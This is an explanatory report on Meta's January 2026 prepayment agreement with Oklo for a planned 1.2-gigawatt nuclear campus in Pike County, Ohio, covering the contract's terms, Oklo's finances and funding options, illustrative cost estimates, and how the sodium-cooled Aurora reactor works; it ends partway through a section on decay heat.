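# Meta and Oklo's 1.2-gigawatt nuclear campus in Pike County, Ohio

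## What Meta and Oklo agreed in January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Meta and Oklo, a California company that develops nuclear reactors, announced an agreement to support a nuclear power campus in Pike County, in southern Ohio. Oklo plans to build the campus in stages, up to 1.2 gigawatts (GW), about the output of one large conventional reactor. Meta wants more electricity on the grid that serves its Ohio data centers, and agreed to pay Oklo for some of the power years before Oklo can deliver any.

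Oklo set out the plan in a press release, which a local bulletin, Powering It All's *Oklo, Meta Announce Agreement in Support of Nuclear Energy Development* (2026), reprinted in full. The campus would stand on 206 acres that Oklo has bought in Pike County. Meta can prepay for power and will provide funding, and Oklo will spend the money on nuclear fuel and Phase 1 of the campus. Oklo scheduled pre-construction work and site characterization, which includes drilling and surveying to learn how much weight the ground can support, to begin in 2026. It hopes to bring Phase 1 online "as early as 2030" and to reach the full 1.2 GW by 2034.

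The payment is the firmest part of the agreement. In a post on X that day, which IBTimes UK's *Oklo Stock Jumps 20% as Meta's £120 Billion Nuclear Gamble Powers AI* reproduced, Oklo wrote that the agreement includes "a binding prepayment" to support fuel procurement. The dates are less firm. In its release, Oklo described the first phase as "targeted" for 2030 and the later growth as "expected." The campus may grow to 1.2 GW if every stage goes ahead.

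The campus would consist of many copies of one plant, the Aurora powerhouse, which Oklo has yet to operate at any size. Each plant would use a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, and the current version is rated at up to 75 megawatts (MW) of electricity. If the Ohio units match the first Aurora, now under construction at Idaho National Laboratory, the site could hold as many as 16 of them, according to Nuclear News' *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026). Oklo has described Phase 1 as about 150 MW, which would be two units. When Oklo first agreed to bring reactors to the area in 2023, it planned two Auroras of 15 MW each, so the planned capacity has since grown forty-fold.

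### The two companies

Jacob DeWitte, Oklo's chief executive, co-founded the company in 2013. It went public on May 9, 2024 by merging with AltC Acquisition Corp., a shell company formed to take another business onto the stock market. Oklo has about 200 employees, according to a company fact sheet from April 2026. It plans to build, own and run its plants and sell the electricity and heat, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US securities regulators. Reactor companies traditionally sell designs and engineering services to utilities instead.

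As of early December 2026, Oklo had sold no electricity from a reactor. It booked its first revenue, $1.2 million, in the second quarter of the year, though it had no working power plant, according to SentiSense's *Oklo Posts First Quarterly Revenue, Stock Rises After Revenue Beat*. For now, the company runs on shareholders' money. Prior (2026), in *Oklo (NYSE: OKLO) Secures DOE Clearance And Fuel Deal*, put its cash and marketable securities at $3.1 billion at the end of September.

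Oklo has started up one reactor, but it is not an Aurora. Groves, a test reactor near Lockhart, Texas, reached first criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) in August 2026, less than a year after groundbreaking, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). It is meant to test the production of isotopes for medicine and industry, and it generates no electricity. On its August earnings call, Oklo (2026) argued that building and starting one reactor "meaningfully reduces execution uncertainty" for later projects. The argument has some merit, because Oklo has now hired and trained operators, loaded fuel and passed a federal safety review, all quickly. But Groves is a small water-cooled pool reactor that uses ordinary low-enriched fuel. An Aurora uses a different coolant and a different fuel, and it has to drive a turbine year after year, so Groves provides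 little evidence about how the reactors planned for Ohio will perform.

Meta's side of the story is simpler. It runs data centers, and it needs electricity for them. It put out a request for nuclear proposals in December 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*, and the January agreements came out of that process. The Ohio use that both companies name is Prometheus, Meta's AI computing cluster in New Albany, near Columbus. CBS News described Prometheus as a 1-gigawatt cluster across multiple data center buildings, due to come online in 2026. (Prometheus Hyperscale, a data-center developer that has signed a non-binding letter of intent with Oklo, is a separate business.)

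CBS News also presented the nuclear agreements as power for Prometheus. Meta (2026) was less specific, saying that the Pike County campus would add power to the regional electricity market and support Meta's operations in the area, which include Prometheus. Meta expected to switch Prometheus on about four years before the earliest date for Phase 1, so the cluster has to start on electricity from other sources. IBTimes UK noted that Hyperion, a larger cluster in Louisiana, is expected to get its early supply from at least three natural gas plants.

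Meta announced two other nuclear agreements on the same day, with the reactor developer TerraPower (up to 2.8 GW from new reactors) and the power company Vistra (about 2.6 GW from three existing plants, including upgrades). Together with Oklo's 1.2 GW, they make up the 6.6 GW that Meta hopes to support by 2035. Oklo's date for the Pike County campus alone is 2034.

### Power, energy and heat

The 1.2 GW (1,200 MW) figure is a measure of power, the rate at which the finished campus could deliver electricity. Customers mostly use and pay for energy, which is power multiplied by time. A plant that delivers 1 MW for one hour and then sits idle for the next has supplied 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) over the two hours, whatever its rating.

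Engineers therefore quote a capacity factor, the energy a plant delivers over some period divided by the energy it would have delivered at full power throughout. US nuclear plants average a little over 90 percent, since they stop mainly for refueling and maintenance. A year has 8,760 hours, so at 90 percent the full campus would yield

1,200 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 ≈ 9,460,000 MWh

or about 9.5 million MWh a year. Phase 1, at 150 MW, would yield about 1.2 million. For comparison, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that drew its full load around the clock would use 8.76 million MWh in a year. The complete campus could match Prometheus on those terms with a little to spare, and Phase 1 could match between an eighth and a seventh of it. CBS News cites a utility rule of thumb that 1 GW can power about 750,000 homes, which would put the campus at 900,000.

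This calculation assumes a 90 percent capacity factor, a figure taken from conventional nuclear plants with decades of operating experience. No Aurora reactor has an operating record yet, and new reactor types have often run well below 90 percent in their first years. For a campus of this size, each ten-percentage-point drop in capacity factor would cut annual output by about 1.05 million MWh, nearly as much as Phase 1 would produce in a year.

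The 1.2 GW figure for the Ohio campus refers to electricity. A reactor produces heat, and turbines and generators typically turn between a third and two-fifths of it into electricity. Most of the rest escapes into air or water. A plant that delivers 75 MW of electricity therefore needs a reactor that produces about 200 MW of heat. Electrical output is usually written as MWe and heat as MWt or MWth, and it helps to check which one a reactor company is quoting.

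The heat comes from splitting atoms, mainly uranium-235. This isotope makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, too little for most reactors. Enrichment raises the share. Centrifuges spin uranium in gas form, which makes the slightly heavier uranium-238 drift outward. Operators draw off the gas nearer the middle and repeat the process through many machines. Ordinary reactor fuel has up to about 5 percent uranium-235. For the Ohio Auroras, Oklo is buying high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which has between 5 and 20 percent. Very few plants in the world produce it.

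### Contracts and regulators

A power purchase agreement, or PPA, is a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity on set terms. Developers value PPAs because banks lend more readily to a plant that has a customer and a price before construction starts. Meta's deal with Vistra includes 20-year PPAs for operating reactors. Oklo's business model also depends on PPAs, but Oklo did not call the Meta agreement a PPA in its January 9 release, and it published no price.

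Oklo has since described the deal as "a long-term clean energy agreement" in a brochure, *Aurora powerhouse project in Pike County, Ohio* (2026), and as a "prepayment agreement" in its Form 10-K. The narrower name in the 10-K is probably the better guide to what the two companies signed, because securities law penalizes misstatements in annual reports. Even a prepayment agreement puts Meta further along than several other potential customers, such as the data-center company Equinix and the oil producer Diamondback Energy, whose agreements with Oklo are non-binding letters of intent.

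Oklo also has to satisfy public authorities and the grid operator before it can sell power from Pike County. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. It examines the design, the site and the company that will run the plant, and can issue a combined license for construction and operation.

The Department of Energy (DOE) oversees the national laboratories, holds government stocks of nuclear material, and can authorize some reactors without an NRC license. Oklo is taking its first Aurora, which it calls Aurora-INL, through the five-step DOE authorization process. Groves also went through DOE authorization, under a DOE pilot program meant to speed up the testing of new designs. A plant built on private land in Ohio to sell electricity commercially would ordinarily need an NRC license, and DOE approval in Idaho or Texas does not provide one.

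PJM operates the transmission grid and the wholesale power market for Ohio and all or part of a dozen other states. It has no role in nuclear safety, but it studies how a new plant would affect the grid and sets the terms for connecting it. All the generators in PJM feed one shared grid, so the electricity Meta uses in New Albany would not come specifically from Oklo. The campus would supply power at one point on the grid and Meta would draw power at another, with payments based on meter readings and contracts.

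### The project in December 2026

On November 12, 2026, ten months after the Meta announcement, Oklo (2026) announced that it had signed contracts for HALEU with Centrus Energy, a uranium enrichment company with a plant in Pike County. World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026) reported the deal the next day. Oklo still called the campus "planned" and did not mention a license application for Ohio. A release about fuel might omit an application, though a company seeking investors would have had good reason to mention one.

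Oklo made its most visible progress in 2026 in other states. The table separates that work from the Ohio project so that the two are not confused.

| | Ohio campus | Oklo's reactors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Purchase of the land (December 2025); prepayment agreement with Meta (January 2026); HALEU contracts with Centrus (November 2026), enough for up to five Auroras, some of them possibly outside Ohio, with deliveries from 2029 | DOE site use permit and an award of five metric tons of recovered fuel material for Aurora-INL |
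| Applied for | No license application in Oklo's November release | Aurora-INL: DOE authorization in progress |
| Approved | No reactor license announced | Aurora-INL: at least the first two of five DOE steps, the second by August 2026 (SentiSense). Groves: DOE clearance for unrestricted operations (November 2026) |
| Built | No powerhouse | Aurora-INL: under construction since September 2025. Groves: complete |

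## Meta's prepayment and who pays for the rest

Meta and Oklo signed the prepayment agreement on January 5, 2026, four days before they announced it. Oklo's most careful account of the contract is a three-sentence passage that appears twice in its 10-K, under recent developments and in the notes to its accounts. In it, Oklo gives the date, names the 1.2 GW campus, and describes "a mechanism for Meta to prepay for power and provide funding." Oklo adds that it will use Meta's money to secure nuclear fuel, which will move Phase 1 forward.

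Oklo has described the uses of the money more broadly elsewhere. Its January press release named both fuel and Phase 1 of the campus, and DeWitte told World Nuclear News that Meta's funding would support "early procurement and development activity." These accounts may well be consistent, since buying fuel is part of developing Phase 1. But the 10-K passage mentions only fuel, so it is not evidence that Meta is paying for reactor vessels, turbines or concrete.

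The prepayment agreement is also not a binding power purchase agreement (PPA). In a March 2026 filing, two months after signing with Meta, Oklo told investors that it had no binding PPA with any customer, and it listed Meta among its "prospective customers," along with Equinix and Diamondback Energy. The announced size of a deal is a poor guide to whether the customer has committed to buy power. In December 2024, Oklo signed a 12 GW "master power agreement" with the data-center company Switch, for ten times the capacity of the Ohio campus, but it lists master power agreements among the types of contract that may not oblige anyone to buy anything.

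According to *Oklo Inc Earnings*, a summary of Oklo's November earnings call by the market-research firm AlphaSense, the agreement has two binding elements, the prepayment and a reservation of capacity, and does not commit Oklo to build the reactors. A capacity reservation normally gives a customer first claim on some of a plant's output, so Meta seems to have bought priority access to power from a campus that Oklo may still decide not to build. The summary is consistent with the 10-K, but it is not a transcript, and Oklo's exact words could matter a good deal here.

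Oklo has described the agreement several times without giving:

- the amount Meta will pay, or has paid already
- the payment dates, and what Oklo has to do to earn each payment
- a price for the power, or a formula for setting one
- how many megawatt-hours Meta is paying for, and over how many years
- whether Meta earns interest while it waits
- whether Meta gets its money back if Oklo is late or cancels
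- who owns the fuel, and whether Meta could claim it if Oklo failed

Machine-written investor sites give figures for the first of these gaps, ranging from $100 million to more than $2 billion, but the figures contradict one another and are unreliable.

Oklo's cash figures suggest that Meta had probably not paid it as much as several hundred million dollars by the end of September. Oklo started 2026 with $1.41 billion in cash and securities. Over the next nine months it raised $2.3 billion from share sales, used $111 million in its operations and spent $281 million on plant and equipment, according to AlphaSense. Those items alone would leave about $3.3 billion, but Oklo reported $3.1 billion, and a large payment from Meta would widen that gap. The evidence is weak because Oklo might hold Meta's money in a restricted account that the $3.1 billion excludes, or might have passed it straight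 to suppliers. But Oklo did not announce the Centrus fuel contracts until November, so the largest fuel payments may be still to come.

### A loan repaid in power

Economically, a prepayment is a loan. The customer pays now, and the developer repays it later in electricity or a discount on electricity. The numbers in the next three paragraphs are invented to show how this works.

Suppose Meta pays Oklo $100 million in 2026, and both sides agree that the money should earn 8 percent a year. If power starts to flow in 2030, four years later, Oklo owes Meta electricity worth

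$100 million × 1.08⁴ ≈ $136 million

At $100 per MWh, Phase 1 would earn about $118 million a year from 1.18 million MWh of output. If Oklo repaid Meta as fast as it could, it would give Meta all of Phase 1's output for nearly 14 months and collect no cash. Oklo would probably repay more slowly, because it would need cash to pay staff. Repaying the debt over ten years at the same 8 percent would take about $20 million a year, equivalent to a $17 discount on every megawatt-hour from Phase 1.

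Both companies can gain from the prepayment. Meta can borrow cheaply, while a bank would charge Oklo a lot more, if it lent at all, because Oklo has no operating power plant. If Meta's cost of funds is 5 percent and Oklo would otherwise pay 12 percent, any interest rate in between earns Meta a profit and saves Oklo money. At 5 percent the $100 million grows to about $122 million by 2030, and at 12 percent to about $157 million. Most of the bargaining over a prepayment is about where in that range to settle.

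Oklo has made one such deal before, on quite different terms from the example. In March 2024 Equinix paid Oklo $25 million under a letter of intent signed the month before, though Oklo doesn't name the customer in the relevant note to its accounts. In return, Equinix got a 36-month right of first refusal on power from certain Oklo plants and a discount on any power it later buys under a 20-year PPA. The discounts must total at least $25 million over the life of the PPA. Oklo calls the money "effectively a nonrefundable upfront payment." At the end of 2025 Oklo still carried the full $25 million as a liability because it had delivered no power.

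The guaranteed part of that deal pays no interest. If Equinix got its $25 million back in equal yearly discounts over 20 years from 2030, those discounts would have been worth less than $8 million in 2024, assuming money could earn 8 percent a year. The only other thing Equinix bought was the right of first refusal, which expires in February 2027, before any Aurora is due to run. Equinix may get more than the minimum discount, but its deal shows that a customer that badly needs power has been willing to give Oklo money on generous terms, including letting Oklo keep it whether or not it builds a plant.

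Equinix's deal could also affect what Meta pays. Oklo promised Equinix "most favored nation" pricing, meaning a price at least as good as its best price for comparable customers, with the discount on top. A very low price for Meta might force Oklo to cut Equinix's price too. In the 10-K, Oklo warned investors that such clauses could limit what it charges other buyers. It did not say whether Meta has one.

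### If the plant is late or never built

Under an ordinary PPA, the customer pays only for power it receives. If the plant opens two years late, the customer buys electricity elsewhere in the meantime, and the developer's shareholders and lenders bear the cost of the idle plant. Under some PPAs, the developer must also pay a penalty for late delivery. Oklo lists such penalties among its risks, along with the chance that customers will cancel.

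A prepayment moves some of this risk to the customer. How much depends on the terms that Oklo has not disclosed.

| | Ordinary PPA | Refundable prepayment | Nonrefundable prepayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant opens on time | Customer pays as power arrives | Customer receives the power it paid for | Customer receives the power it paid for |
| Plant opens late | Developer carries the cost, and may owe penalties | Developer owes more each year, if the contract includes interest | Customer waits, and loses the return on its money unless the contract includes interest |
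| Plant never opens | Developer's shareholders and lenders lose | Developer repays the customer, if it still has the cash | Customer loses its payment |

With the same hypothetical $100 million, a delay from 2030 to 2032 raises Oklo's debt from $136 million to $159 million if interest keeps accruing. If the contract instead fixes the amount of power in advance, Oklo owes the same megawatt-hours in 2032 as it would have in 2030, and Meta bears the cost of waiting.

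A refund clause would protect Meta only if Oklo could pay. Today Oklo could repay a nine-figure sum without much trouble. But the events most likely to stop the Ohio campus, such as a design that performs badly in Idaho or a refusal by the NRC, would also hurt the rest of Oklo's business, because every Aurora shares the same basic design. Meta would then be asking for its money when Oklo was least able to repay it. Lenders usually reduce this risk by taking security, a legal claim on some asset if the borrower fails.

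Fuel would be fairly good security for Meta's prepayment. HALEU is scarce and other reactor developers want it, so enriched uranium bought for Ohio would keep much of its value if Oklo canceled the campus, unlike drilling, design work or foundations. This may be one reason to direct Meta's money toward fuel, though Oklo has not given its reasons. Meta would benefit only if it owned the fuel or held a claim on it. Otherwise, Oklo could use the fuel in an Aurora reactor in another state, leaving Meta with only an unsecured promise from Oklo.

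Three days after the announcement, Choudhury (2026) argued in *What META's 1.2 GW Deal Means for OKLO's Ohio Nuclear Build* that Meta's upfront funding lowers the project's early-stage risk. The funding does lower Oklo's risk, since Oklo can spend a customer's cash before it has a license, but the reactors are about as likely as before to be late or over budget. If the payment is nonrefundable, Meta has agreed to share any loss.

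### What the campus might cost

The prepayment covers only part of the cost, and most of the rest falls to Oklo because it plans to build and own its plants. It has no utility partner in Ohio to absorb an overrun. In its 10-K, Oklo argued that owning its plants gives it a reason to keep costs down over each plant's whole life and lets it keep the profit when a plant runs well. It also conceded that the model "exposes us directly to the costs of building, owning, and operating" its plants.

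Oklo's best-known cost estimate dates from 2023, when it was preparing to go public. It told investors that an Aurora, then a 15 MW design, would cost less than $70 million, or under $4,700 per kilowatt (kW) of capacity. In the 10-K, Oklo said it was still evaluating its overall costs, that fuel prices had risen significantly in recent years, and that its first few plants would probably run into unexpected costs and delays. Aurora-INL should provide the first real figure, once Oklo publishes its cost.

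Until then, other companies' projects are a better guide. The table applies their costs per kilowatt to the 150 MW of Phase 1 and to the full 1.2 GW.

| Project | Size | Cost | Cost per kW | Phase 1 at this rate | Campus at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklo's 2023 estimate | 15 MW | Under $70 million | Under $4,700 | $0.7 billion | $5.6 billion |
| TerraPower, Wyoming (2021 estimate) | 345 MW | Up to $4 billion | $11,600 | $1.7 billion | $13.9 billion |
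| Darlington, Ontario, four small reactors (2025 budget) | 1,200 MW | C$20.9 billion, about US$15 billion | $12,500 | $1.9 billion | $15 billion |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia (completed 2024) | 2,234 MW | About $35 billion | $15,700 | $2.4 billion | $18.8 billion |
| NuScale, Idaho (2023 estimate, canceled that year) | 462 MW | $9.3 billion | $20,100 | $3 billion | $24 billion |

These totals are not strictly comparable because they come from different years, and some include interest paid during construction while others may not. Only Vogtle's total is for a finished plant, which its owners originally expected to cost less than half as much. TerraPower's reactor is the closest to an Aurora in design, since both are sodium-cooled fast reactors, but it is more than four times the size. Darlington is the closest in scale, with several small reactors on one site totaling the same 1.2 GW.

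The rest of this section assumes a cost of $10,000 per kW, which puts Phase 1 at $1.5 billion and the full campus at $12 billion. This is a round number for illustration, and it is favorable to Oklo, since all four of the outside projects come out higher. Oklo would say that its reactors should be simpler to build. It also expects "substantial cost reductions" after its first few plants, partly because Aurora-INL includes extra equipment for testing fuel that later plants will not need. If the 14 units after Phase 1 each cost a third less than the first two, the campus would cost $8.5 billion.

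At $10,000 per kW, Phase 1 would cost $1.5 billion to build. An investor who wanted to recover that over 30 years, with an 8 percent return, would need about $133 million a year, but Phase 1 would bring in $118 million at the hypothetical price of $100 per MWh. The plant would need about $113 per MWh just to cover its construction, before Oklo paid for replacement fuel, staff, security or insurance. So either the Auroras have to cost well under $10,000 per kW, Meta has to pay well over $100 per MWh, or someone else has to cover part of the cost.

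In the 10-K, Oklo wrote that its plants "could be operating cash flow positive from the first year." Operating cash flow is a plant's revenue minus its running costs, so it leaves out the cost of building the plant. For example, a reactor that cost $1.5 billion to build and earned $50 million a year after running costs would have positive operating cash flow, but it would take 30 years to recover its construction cost, even without interest.

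Delay raises the total cost through interest, even if construction spending stays the same. If Oklo spread the $1.5 billion evenly over three years, interest at 8 percent would add roughly $180 million by the time the plant opened. Each further year of delay would add more than $120 million. Land is a very small part of the cost. Oklo valued all the land it owned at $5.1 million on its books at the end of 2025.

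### What Oklo has to spend

Oklo's $3.1 billion is an unusually large sum for a reactor developer with almost no revenue. It is about twice the illustrative cost of Phase 1 and would cover about a quarter of the cost of the full campus.

Shareholders supplied nearly all of it. Oklo raised most of the money through at-the-market programs, in which brokers sell new shares gradually at the market price. In January 2026 it sold 12.4 million shares at an average of $96.95, for $1.2 billion, and by the end of September its share sales for the year had reached $2.3 billion. The company earned $72 million in net interest and dividends over those nine months, many times what it has earned from customers, but lost $123 million overall.

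Oklo's spending is rising too. In March, the company expected its operations to use $80 million to $100 million of cash in 2026. By November the range was $120 million to $150 million, according to AlphaSense, with another $400 million to $500 million for plant and equipment. At that combined rate of $520 million to $650 million a year, $3.1 billion would last about five or six years. A two-unit plant in Ohio would raise the rate considerably. To finish Phase 1 by 2030, Oklo would have to spend most of the $1.5 billion in 2028 and 2029, on top of its other spending.

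Oklo's cash also has to finish Aurora-INL and a fuel fabrication plant in Idaho. The company plans a second isotope reactor, Groves-2, and a fuel recycling facility in Tennessee, for which it has outlined up to $1.68 billion of investment. At these figures, the Tennessee facility and Phase 1 would together cost about $3.2 billion, slightly more than Oklo has, and that excludes any further spending in Idaho. Oklo could postpone the Tennessee facility, but it can't easily postpone the Idaho projects because it needs a working Aurora to persuade anyone to pay for the others.

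Groves-1, the small test reactor in Texas, is the only reactor Oklo has paid for from start to finish. According to AlphaSense, it cost about $65 million to build and $10 million to fuel. The total is 5 percent of the illustrative figure for Phase 1.

The funding gap gets much bigger after Phase 1. Going from 150 MW to 1.2 GW would cost another $10.5 billion at $10,000 per kW. On Oklo's timetable, most of that spending would fall between 2030 and 2034, at about $2.6 billion a year. The two Phase 1 reactors would earn about $118 million a year over the same period, so on anything like this schedule Oklo will need outside money for nearly all of the cost of the other 14.

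### Where the remainder could come from

Oklo could sell more shares without asking shareholders, since it had about 287 million authorized shares neither issued nor reserved at the end of 2025. The difficulty is the share price, which fell from above $170 in October 2025 to $71.76 at the end of the year. At the year-end price, the 173.6 million shares outstanding in March 2026 would be worth about $12.5 billion, close to the illustrative cost of the campus.

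The lower Oklo's share price, the more of the company it has to sell to raise the same amount. Suppose it put all its $3.1 billion into the campus and raised the other $8.9 billion from shareholders. At $170 a share, it would need to issue about 52 million new shares, increasing the March count by 30 percent. At $71.76, it would need 124 million, an increase of 71 percent. It would probably have to accept an even lower price, since investors who expect many new shares tend to sell. Oklo was wise to raise so much money while its stock was popular, but it shouldn't assume it can always do so again. A setback at Aurora-INL would lower the share price when Oklo most needed to sell shares.

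Power companies usually borrow to build plants. In project finance, a developer sets up a separate company to own one plant, and banks lend to that company against the plant's future earnings. Oklo lists project finance among the attractions of its model, but lenders will want a binding PPA, which Oklo still lacked in March, and evidence that the reactor works. A PPA with Meta would largely meet the first requirement, but only Aurora-INL can provide the evidence. Phase 1 construction has to begin before Aurora-INL has run for long, so bank debt looks unlikely to cover more than a small share of the cost.

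The prepayment could also make it harder for Oklo to borrow, because Oklo can't sell the electricity it owes Meta for cash to repay a bank. In the invented example, Meta's discount takes about 17 percent of Phase 1 revenue for ten years. A lender would deduct that before deciding how much to lend, and would probably insist on being repaid before Meta if the money ran short.

The federal government can lend to projects that banks won't. The Department of Energy's loan office guaranteed about $12 billion of borrowing for Vogtle, and its loans are cheaper than private ones because the government carries the risk. Oklo said in its 10-K that its plans include government funding, but warned that it might not get any. The department has to find a reasonable prospect of repayment, so it would have the same questions about the reactor and the PPA. Federal loans might still be the most plausible source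 of large-scale debt for the middle phases of the campus, after Phase 1 has run for a while and before commercial banks are willing to lend.

Tax credits are more dependable. Under current law, the owner of a new nuclear plant can claim either an investment credit, normally 30 percent of eligible construction costs, or a credit for each megawatt-hour it sells in the first ten years. Congress cut back these credits for wind and solar in 2025 but kept them at full value for nuclear plants that begin construction by the end of 2033. An owner without enough taxable profit to use its credits can sell them to another company for cash, which matters to Oklo because it is losing money.

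A 30 percent credit would be worth up to $450 million on Phase 1 and $3.6 billion on the full campus. It would cut the price needed to cover construction from $113 to about $79 per MWh, making the hypothetical $100 price look possible. At that price, a two-reactor plant would still have a tight budget of about $25 million a year for fuel, staff and everything else. An owner earns the credit only when the plant enters service, so Oklo would have to raise the whole $1.5 billion first, perhaps with a short-term loan against the credit.

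Oklo could also let someone else own part of the plant. Infrastructure funds often buy stakes in wind and solar farms, and a utility, or Meta itself, might do the same with a reactor. Oklo's stated plans allow for this. It wrote that it intends to raise money at the level of individual assets as well as the whole company, and to offer customers more flexible arrangements as its technology matures. Selling half of Phase 1 would bring in perhaps $750 million and cost Oklo half the profit. It would also be a retreat from the build, own and operate model, which Oklo presents as its main advantage over other reactor developers.

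On the November call, Oklo mentioned virtual PPAs as another possibility for future campuses, according to AlphaSense. Under a virtual PPA, the plant sells its electricity on the open market. If the market price falls below an agreed level, the customer pays the plant the difference, and if it rises above that level, the plant pays the customer. This would suit Ohio, where Oklo and Meta would both be connected to the PJM grid at different points. The arrangement gives the plant the steady income that lenders want, but Oklo gets no cash from it until the plant is running.

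The most likely outcome is a mix of funding sources. Oklo's own cash, Meta's prepayment and a loan against future tax credits could probably pay for Phase 1 if it cost about $1.5 billion and Oklo limited its spending in Tennessee. If Phase 1 cost much more than $2 billion, Oklo would need to sell more shares or find a partner. The other 14 reactors depend on lenders and investors who have little reason to commit until they have seen Phase 1 run.

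### Whether other electricity customers pay

Technology companies often argue that deals like this one add nothing to other people's electricity bills. In Ohio, this is mostly true of the cost of building the plant.

Who pays for a cost overrun can depend on whether the builder is a regulated utility. Georgia Power is one, with customers who cannot switch to a rival, and state regulators let it add much of Vogtle's cost to their bills, some of it years before the reactors ran. Oklo has no captive customers, and no regulator sets a rate that guarantees it a return. If Phase 1 costs $3 billion instead of $1.5 billion, Oklo can't pass the difference on to households in Columbus. Its shareholders would lose first, then its lenders, and Meta too if its prepayment is nonrefundable.

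State lawmakers could change this. In 2019 Ohio's legislature voted to add a charge to electricity bills to support two existing nuclear plants, then repealed it in 2021 after a bribery scandal. The Meta deal, as Oklo describes it, doesn't depend on such a subsidy. How the campus affects grid costs is a separate question from how the plant is financed.

Taxpayers are more exposed than ratepayers. If Oklo claims a 30 percent credit on a $12 billion campus, the federal government gives up $3.6 billion in revenue. If Oklo also gets a federal loan and then fails, the Treasury could lose part of the loan. Many Ohio households would pay a little of this through their federal taxes, as would taxpayers in other states.

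## How the Aurora reactor works

The Ohio campus would consist of many copies of Oklo's Aurora powerhouse. Each would make about 200 MW of heat by splitting uranium, carry the heat away in liquid sodium, and use it to boil water for a steam turbine that generates up to 75 MW of electricity. The US government ran a smaller plant of this kind, Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. Oklo wrote in its 10-K that EBR-II had demonstrated the technology the company now wants to commercialize. That claim is fair for the fuel and coolant but less so for the size, since EBR-II generated only about 20 MW of electricity and much of the safety argument depends on size.

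### From fission to electricity

The Aurora's fuel is a metal alloy of uranium and zirconium, according to NucNet, while most reactors use uranium oxide, a ceramic. Metal conducts heat much better, so the middle of a metal fuel pin stays cooler at the same power. EBR-II also used metal fuel. In *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) described pins about a third of a centimeter thick inside stainless steel tubes, or cladding, with sodium filling the gap.

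When a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235, the atom releases heat and two or three more neutrons. If exactly one of these splits another atom, the reactor runs at steady power. In water-cooled reactors, the neutrons slow down by bouncing off the hydrogen in the water. Sodium slows them much less, so in a fast reactor they are still moving at high speed when they hit the fuel.

Pumps push sodium up between the pins. At EBR-II it normally entered the core at 371 °C and left at 473 °C, according to Chang, Mohr and colleagues, in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*. The heat it carried away equals the flow, times the heat needed to warm a kilogram of sodium by one degree, times the rise in temperature:

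485 kg/s × 1.27 kJ per kg per °C × 102 °C ≈ 62,800 kW

This matches EBR-II's rating of 62.5 MW of heat. An Aurora producing 200 MW of heat would have to pump about 1,550 kg of sodium per second for the same temperature rise. NucNet lists a somewhat higher outlet temperature for the Aurora, 500 °C.

The hot sodium passes through a heat exchanger, where it warms a second, separate loop of sodium that boils water in the steam generator. Neutrons make the sodium in the first loop radioactive, and sodium reacts violently with water, so the second loop keeps the radioactive sodium away from the water if the steam generator leaks. The steam then spins a turbine, as in a conventional power plant. Oklo lists steam turbine generators among the parts it is sourcing.

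### Why the fuel needs more uranium-235

A slow neutron is a few hundred times more likely to split a given uranium-235 atom than to be captured by a given uranium-238 atom, but a fast neutron is only about six times more likely.

A fast neutron is about six times as likely to split a given atom of uranium-235 as to be captured by a given atom of uranium-238. Fuel for water-cooled reactors typically contains 4 percent uranium-235, or 24 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. In that fuel, fast neutrons would cause about 6/24, or a quarter, as many fissions as captures, so only one neutron in five would cause a fission. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons and would lead to 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 more fissions, so the chain reaction would die out. At 20 percent uranium-235, there are only four atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and three neutrons in five cause a fission.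 Each fission then leads to 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 more, enough to sustain the reaction after some neutrons escape from the core or are absorbed by steel. This simple count leaves out several smaller effects, but it explains why Oklo needs HALEU.

EBR-II's fuel was enriched much further, to 63 percent uranium-235, according to *Dr. John Sackett*, a paper and career summary by the engineer who directed EBR-II in its last years. HALEU is limited to 20 percent, the level above which regulators class uranium as highly enriched. An Aurora core therefore has to be larger than an EBR-II core of the same power, and it holds far more uranium-238.

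A big advantage of fast neutrons is that they readily split plutonium, which can form when uranium-238 captures a neutron. They can also split several other heavy elements that build up in used fuel. This is why Oklo hopes eventually to run its plants on recycled fuel.

### Sodium compared with water

Most water-cooled power reactors run at around 300 °C, where water stays liquid only under high pressure. Oklo's reactor is cooled by sodium, which boils at almost 900 °C and so stays liquid without being pressurized. In a 2020 comparison, Oklo gave about 150 atmospheres for a large water-cooled reactor and near-atmospheric pressure for its own. The low pressure means that the reactor needs no thick pressure vessel and that leaking coolant does not flash into steam and burst out.

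Sodium also causes little corrosion in steel. When workers drained EBR-II, they found no corrosion on stainless steel that had spent 35 years in hot sodium, according to Sackett. Sackett also reported that workers' radiation doses there were less than a tenth of those at comparable water-cooled plants.

Sodium has disadvantages as a coolant. It burns in air and reacts with water to produce heat and hydrogen. It freezes at 98 °C, so operators have to keep the pipes warm when the plant is idle. It is also opaque, so they move fuel without seeing it. Sackett called EBR-II's fuel handling one of its more complicated features, and staff often had to clean a large rotating seal above the reactor by hand to stop it from sticking.

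Boiling is a more serious concern because it can speed up the chain reaction in a sodium-cooled fast reactor. In an ordinary reactor, the water slows the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction fades if the water boils away. Sackett wrote that sodium boiling would probably cause a severe power surge in a reactor with oxide fuel. The safety of a sodium-cooled reactor therefore depends on keeping the sodium well below its boiling point, even when pumps or shutdown systems fail.

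### Why a hot core loses power

In an accident, the chain reaction has to stop, and something has to remove the heat that radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing afterward. This decay heat is about 6.5 percent of full power just after shutdown and about 1.5 percent an hour later. For a 200 MW Aurora, that is 13 MW and then 3 MW.

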